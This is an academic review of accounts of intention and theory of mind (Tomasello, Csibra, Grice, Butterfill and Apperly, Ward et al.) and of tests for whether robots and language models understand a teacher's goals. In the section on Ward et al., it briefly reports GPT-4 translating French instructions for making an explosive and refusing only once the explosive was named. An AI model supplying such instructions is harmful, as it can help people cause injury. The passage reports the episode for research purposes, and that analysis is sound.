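Such a test could show whether a language model acts on what it knows about a user. It would not settle whether the model has a theory of mind, because researchers disagree about what that requires. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between the scientific and engineering views of it. Some accounts require a learner to represent what is in the teacher's mind, while others suggest that it could do most of the same things with a much less demanding ability.

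### Goals, plans and a motive to share

Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) distinguish three levels at which an observer can understand an action. Suppose a robot watches a teacher drop a cup on her way to a shelf, pick it up and carry it the rest of the way. At the lowest level, the robot sees that she moves by herself, unlike the cup, but doesn't understand that her first attempt failed. At the middle level, it understands that she has a goal, and that she checks whether she has reached it and tries again if she hasn't. At the highest level, it also understands that she chose her plan for a reason, such as holding the cup by its handle because the tea is hot, so it would expect her to hold a cold cup differently. Infants seem to reach these levels at about six, nine and fourteen months.

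Tomasello and colleagues think that human culture requires more than understanding what others are trying to do. Chimpanzees seem to understand trying, since they wait longer for a person who fumbles while giving them food than for one who refuses to hand it over. But they don't point things out to each other, and they rarely do anything that looks like working together. Tomasello and colleagues argue that people also have a motive to share goals, attention and feelings, which leads to shared intentionality. Two people with shared intentionality each want to do something together, and each keeps both roles in mind. For example, one holds a box steady while the other cuts it open, and they could swap roles.

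In *A few reasons why we don't share Tomasello et al.'s intuitions*, Gergely and Csibra (2005) reply that there is no need to assume a basic motive to share. They argue that joint collaboration requires only an understanding of intentional action and the human ability to communicate relevant information. In *Infant Pointing*, Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra likewise suggest that a one-year-old who points is asking for information.

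Whichever side is right, a motive to share doesn't seem necessary for understanding. Tomasello and colleagues themselves present evidence that chimpanzees understand some goals without wanting to share them. Similarly, a burglar who watches a householder hide her key understands her intention without wanting to share it. The motive may still make a learner more attentive and helpful. However, a robot must be able to represent a shared goal. If the teacher wants to put the cups away with the robot, and it finishes the job while she is on the phone, it has misunderstood her.

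Tomasello (2025) suggests in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that AI research could learn from the evolution of agency. The animals on the line leading to humans controlled their behaviour with increasingly complex architectures, and humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. In *Agency and Intentionality*, from the same year, he describes the basic agent as a feedback control system that pursues goals, decides how best to reach them and monitors the results. A designer following this order would build an agent that could manage its own actions before trying to make it collaborate.

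That may be a good way to make machines more like people, but it is doubtful that machines need it to understand people, because the Bayesian program that watched the infant videos identified goals without pursuing any. Agency without understanding is also common. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, such as planning and learning, that a system can have to different degrees. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a simple agent. They list theory of mind and joint planning separately, among capacities that only more sophisticated agents have.

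### Commitment and communication

For Bratman, the commitment in an intention also shapes how a person thinks about what to do next. Someone who has decided to shelve a cup normally stops asking herself whether to do it. She works out any missing steps and rules out conflicting plans.

If an observer knew only that the teacher would much rather sit down, it would expect her to abandon the cup, but it would expect her to shelve the cup before sitting down if it also knew that she intended to.

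This kind of persistence is fairly easy to add to a model of desires. One version of Baker and colleagues' program already includes the assumption that a dot usually keeps its goal. A designer could apply the same assumption to the steps of a plan, so the program would predict that a teacher who had chosen the left of two equally good shelves would return to it after a phone call. Perhaps an observer needs nothing more to track the teacher's commitments, but it would then be tracking what she has settled on as well as what she wants, which is what Bratman's account requires.

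A teacher who wants to be understood has a more complicated intention. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that to mean something by an action is to intend an audience to respond because it recognises that intention. He imagined showing a man either a photograph or a drawing of his wife being too familiar with someone else. The photograph would inform him even if he found it by chance, but the drawing would inform him only if he realised that the person who drew it was trying to tell him something.

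Most demonstrations work like the photograph. A robot can learn where cups go from a teacher who doesn't know it is watching. But suppose the teacher has no cup, so she catches the robot's eye, closes her empty hand as if around a handle, and moves it to the shelf. The mime achieves nothing as an ordinary action, so a robot that assumed she was only doing a task would learn nothing useful. A robot that responded by shelving a cup might have recognised what she was trying to convey, or it might have learned from earlier examples to respond to this gesture that way. Testing the robot with mimes unlike any in its training would help researchers tell which.

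Critics object that Grice's account makes communication too difficult for infants, who communicate before they show any clear sign of reasoning about nested intentions. Scarafone argues in a thesis that there is no convincing evidence that infants reason about minds in the way the standard view requires. The alternative is that communication creates commitments, which people can act on without knowing it. On this view, a teacher who says "watch" commits herself to showing something worth watching, and a pupil can rely on that without considering her wish to be understood. This plausibly explains familiar signals, but it is harder to see how it would explain a pupil's success with a completely new mime.

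Kaplan and Hafner (2006), in *The challenges of joint attention*, make a similar demand of robots that look where people look. They describe several situations that only resemble joint attention. Two robots may turn towards a toy because it squeaks. One robot may follow another's gaze because it has learned, perhaps through RL, that this often leads to something interesting. Even two robots that look at a toy rabbit, each informed that the other is looking, may not be attending to the same thing. One may want to play with the rabbit while the other is only drawn to its colour.

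Kaplan and Hafner define joint attention as a coordinated and collaborative activity in which each agent has the goal of attending to the same aspect of the world. Each agent must be able to detect and direct attention, take turns, and understand that others have intentions that may differ from its own. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for two agents looking at the same thing. If we accept the stricter definition, the fact that a robot seems to share attention is not independent evidence that it understands intentions, because we would have to establish that understanding before calling its behavior joint attention.

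### Predicting actions with simpler ideas

*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the action by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's mental state.

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds use the first kind of explanation, which they call the teleological stance. The infant relates an action to an outcome and to the physical situation, assuming that actions bring about outcomes by the most efficient means available. A robot could use the same principle when a teacher carries a cup around a chair. The detour is efficient if the action is directed at the shelf and the chair blocks the direct route, and the robot can work this out without reasoning about her mind.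 In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely argue that reading goals in this way helps with predicting actions as they happen and learning from others, and these two abilities are most of what a robot pupil needs.

The teleological stance has trouble explaining inefficient actions. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that people all over the world regularly watch dance and ritual, although the usual theories treat inefficient movement as evidence against a goal. One solution is to treat the movements themselves as the goal. This explains a dancer's movements, but not those of a teacher who lifts a cup unusually high so that a robot will notice it.

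A teacher's mistaken belief causes a more basic problem. Suppose she takes the long way to the kitchen because she wrongly thinks the nearer door is locked. An observer that judges her route by the actual state of the door will conclude that she had a reason to prefer the long way, and may copy it. To see that she only wanted to reach the kitchen, the observer has to consider what she believed.

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, look for a way to do this without a full concept of belief. They imagine someone who has never heard of toxins but avoids food that smells foul. She avoids a good deal of poisonous food, because smell is a useful guide to toxicity. They ask whether belief also "has something like an odour".

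Butterfill and Apperly suggest that an observer could predict what someone will do because of a false belief without representing beliefs as such. The observer could record where each person last came across each object, a relation they call registration. If someone moves the teacher's cup from the table to a cupboard while she is out of the room, the observer will expect her to look for it on the table.

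Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, also describe a simple way an observer might identify the goal of a movement. The observer's motor system partly plans the observed movement, as if to reach a certain outcome, and drops that outcome if the movement doesn't match the plan. This process represents the outcome but not the intention behind the movement. It also works only for actions the observer is able to plan. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learners, which used their own policies to interpret a teacher, have a similar limit.

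Critics quoted in the same article object that people draw on general knowledge to work out goals, and that a quick, largely self-contained process could not do this. Butterfill and Apperly reply with a comparison to counting. Infants can keep track of up to three objects at a time. As they grow, they use this ability in more sophisticated decisions, such as which of two boxes of food to crawl towards, but the limit remains. A minimal theory of mind could likewise contribute to clever behaviour while remaining limited.

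One such limit concerns identity. Suppose a cup is red on one side and white on the other. The teacher sees its red side while it is on the table, then leaves. Someone moves the cup to the draining board and turns it round, so from the doorway she now sees a white cup there and can't see the table. If she wants the red cup, she will go to the table. An observer that only records where she last came across each object will expect her to go to the draining board, because that is where she last saw this cup. Butterfill and Apperly cite evidence that the eye movements of three-year-olds, and of adults in one task, take account of a person's mistaken belief that an object exists but not of a mistaken belief about which object it is.

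Researchers can use this limit to test how a system tracks beliefs. If a robot correctly predicts what people will do whenever an object has moved, but fails with the two-coloured cup, it is probably using something like registration.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it and assuming that it acts rationally. We can apply the same standard to understanding. A robot knows what each teacher wants if assuming so is the best way to predict what it will do with new teachers and after failed demonstrations, however its network works.

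In a well-known objection from 1981, Ned Block, another philosopher, imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a vast table. The machine predictably behaves as if it understood, but all the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the table. No real robot could store a table that covered everything, so the objection is mainly one of principle. In practice, researchers can run only a limited number of tests, and a robot may pass them with a shortcut that fails in a different kitchen. Jha and colleagues' program, for instance, predicted people well from scripts that need not mention goals. Evidence about a robot's internal workings can help researchers decide which predictions to trust, and Dennett could accept that without changing his view.

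Both sides face a serious objection. The demanding accounts may describe something that people seldom do. Butterfill and Apperly cite evidence that adults sometimes automatically track what others see and believe, while at other times reasoning about beliefs takes attention and working memory. It would be unfair to require a robot to reason about beliefs all the time if people don't. The simpler accounts fail when two teachers face the same situation and differ only in how they think of it. Adults who stop to think can work out what the teacher will do about the two-coloured cup. A robot that understands intentions should be able to do the same when it matters, even if it usually relies on a quicker method.

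### Definitions precise enough to apply

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a mathematical definition of intention. To a first approximation, an agent intends to cause an outcome $o$ with its action $a$ if there is another action $a'$ that would be just as good, provided that $a'$ were also certain to cause $o$. In simplified notation, with $U$ for the value of what happens to the agent, this means

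$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ o \text{ certain}]$$

Suppose the teacher values having a cup on the shelf at 10 and the effort of carrying it there at −2. Carrying it will also wake the cat, but she doesn't care whether the cat wakes up. Carrying the cup is then worth 8 to her, and sitting down is worth 0. If the cup were certain to end up on the shelf anyway, sitting down would be worth 10 and she would do that instead, so she intends the cup to be on the shelf. Waking the cat is a side effect, because she would still carry the cup if the cat were certain to wake up anyway.

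The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test, because people often act for several reasons. If the teacher wants to tidy up and to keep the cup away from a toddler, she may need both reasons to get up from her chair. The definition then counts both outcomes as intended, but not the one involving the cat.

This account of intention also gives sensible results when an action fails. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot surgeon operating on a patient who would certainly die without surgery. The patient dies anyway. The robot did not intend the death, because the certainty that the patient would die without surgery gives it no reason to withhold the operation. For the same reason, the teacher who drops her cup does not intend it to land on the floor.

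An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, partly because he did not know who it was. As with the two-coloured cup, this case depends on how a person thinks of an object as well as where the object is.

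Researchers can rarely examine an agent's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. They make an outcome certain and check whether the agent changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, one RL agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It kept running right even when the coin was directly in front of it, so it had not been running there just to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. GPT-4, instructed to make a user say "banana", stopped hinting once the user had said it, but continued when the user said "apple".

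Another result shows how hard it can be to infer intentions from behaviour. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. According to the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the word appeared in the request. They prove that the test matches their definition of intention for an agent that responds perfectly to every change in its situation, which neither people nor language models do.

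The definition concerns an agent's own intentions, so satisfying it does not show that the agent understands anyone else's. A robot could apply it to a teacher by working out whether she would still carry the cup if someone else were certain to shelve it. To do that, it would need to know fairly well what she values, what she believes and what else she could do. The definition also captures her reason for acting better than it captures her commitment. Ward and colleagues treat choosing a policy as a commitment to its later actions, but this leaves out Bratman's point that people resist reconsidering what they have decided.

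For understanding others, Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers a definition with two steps. The observer learns a process $f$ that produces a model $m$ of a person or a type of person. The model then takes a situation and returns what Cuzzolin calls insights about that person:

$$f: 2^{\mathcal{A}} \to \mathcal{M} \qquad\qquad m: \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{O}$$

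Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, and $2^{\mathcal{A}}$ contains every group of them, including single agents. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of possible models, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of situations and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of insights, such as an intention, an emotion or a likely next action. The observer keeps updating $f$ as it gains experience.

This suits a robot that works with several people, since it can keep a separate model of each. But the definition is too permissive to settle what counts as understanding, because a program that only predicted the teacher's next step would satisfy it. Cuzzolin wants machines that can also explain why people act. The principles behind the definition are more informative. For example, the observer should use its own thinking as a first guess about a stranger's, look for new evidence when someone's behaviour is ambiguous, and handle thoughts about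 other people's thoughts. Cuzzolin also doubts that anyone could realistically train such a machine on the true mental states of real people. This is a problem for methods that learn goals from a simulator's answers.

Both definitions leave open what an observer should do when the teacher's goal is new to it. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, sorts ways of inferring goals by whether they work for unfamiliar goals and whether they involve imagining something other than what the observer sees.

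| | Familiar goals | Unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|
| Works from what happened | Goal attribution | Action imitation |
| Imagines alternatives | Theory of mind | Theory of environment |

Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the postal service watches someone post a letter. According to Uchiyama, goal attribution and theory of mind both fail here because they search only among goals the observer already knows. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has the same limit. An imitator can copy the action by treating it as a goal in itself, but will learn only to put paper in a box. An observer with a "theory of environment" would take its failure to explain the action as a sign that the box has an unknown function, and would explore to find out what it is.

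When an observer can't explain an action, that failure is a useful signal, which a program with a fixed list of goals would miss. But Uchiyama draws the limits of theory of mind too narrowly. An observer can combine familiar ideas into a new goal, as AssistanceZero did with houses nobody had listed, or it can ask. Exploring also has limits, because an observer who discovers that letters travel still has to work out whether this person wanted to pay a bill or send a birthday card.

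### Five requirements

A system could meet or fail each of the following requirements, which combine the most useful parts of these accounts.

| Requirement | An example of a test | How far researchers agree |
|---|---|---|
| It represents the teacher's goal separately from its own | A robot that is washing plates predicts which shelf she is heading for, keeps washing, and uses the prediction if she later needs help | Disputed: whether successful behaviour is enough |
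| It takes account of her constraints and beliefs | Someone moves her cup while she is out. She reaches for the empty spot, and the robot brings her the cup | Constraints agreed; beliefs disputed |
| It distinguishes ends from means, side effects and accidents | She wakes the cat and drops the cup on her way to the shelf. The robot shelves the cup and leaves the cat alone | Largely agreed, except on how to understand her choice of means |
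| It recognises teaching as teaching | It follows a mime it has never seen, but ignores a similar movement when she is only stretching | Disputed |
| It does all this with unfamiliar people | It passes the other tests with people who did not appear in its training | Agreed as a test |

The dispute over separate goals is about what it means to represent a goal. Any learner that can help one person and refuse another must in some way distinguish their goals from its own. On Dennett's view, a robot that reliably makes this distinction has met the requirement. More demanding views also require an internal representation of the teacher's goal that guides the robot's behavior. Editing the robot's estimate of the goal, as researchers edited the Sokoban agent's plan, would be a fair test of whether it has one.

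The right standard for understanding beliefs depends on what is claimed about the robot. Registration is enough for a robot that fetches cups for people who don't know where the cups are. If its designers say that it understands what people believe, it should also pass the test with the two-coloured cup. A robot that used only the teleological stance would fail even the simpler test of the moved cup, so that standard is too low for a robot that has to interpret people's mistakes.

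The same disagreement affects how a learner should interpret the teacher's choice of means. Tomasello and colleagues think an observer should see her as choosing a plan in light of what she knows. Gergely and Csibra think one-year-olds only judge whether the action is efficient in the actual circumstances. The locked-door example distinguishes these views. A robot that understands her choice will use the nearer door once it finds it open, even though she took the long way round.

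Recognising teaching is the most doubtful of the five as a general requirement. A robot could understand people's goals and plans very well without ever noticing that someone was teaching it. It would miss only their communicative intentions, and so would have trouble with mimed actions, exaggerated movements and examples that a teacher chose to rule something out. But as Milli and Dragan found, a robot that assumes someone is teaching it can also misunderstand people who aren't. The requirement should therefore apply only to systems that are supposed to learn from deliberate teaching, and those systems should also be able to tell when nobody is teaching them.

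Few would object to testing a robot with unfamiliar people, because it could otherwise pass the other tests by memorising one teacher's habits. It is less clear how unfamiliar their goals should be. People who understand intentions can still be baffled by a goal that is new to them, as a guest might be when a host warms a teapot. It seems reasonable to expect no more of a robot than of the guest, who can ask the host to explain.
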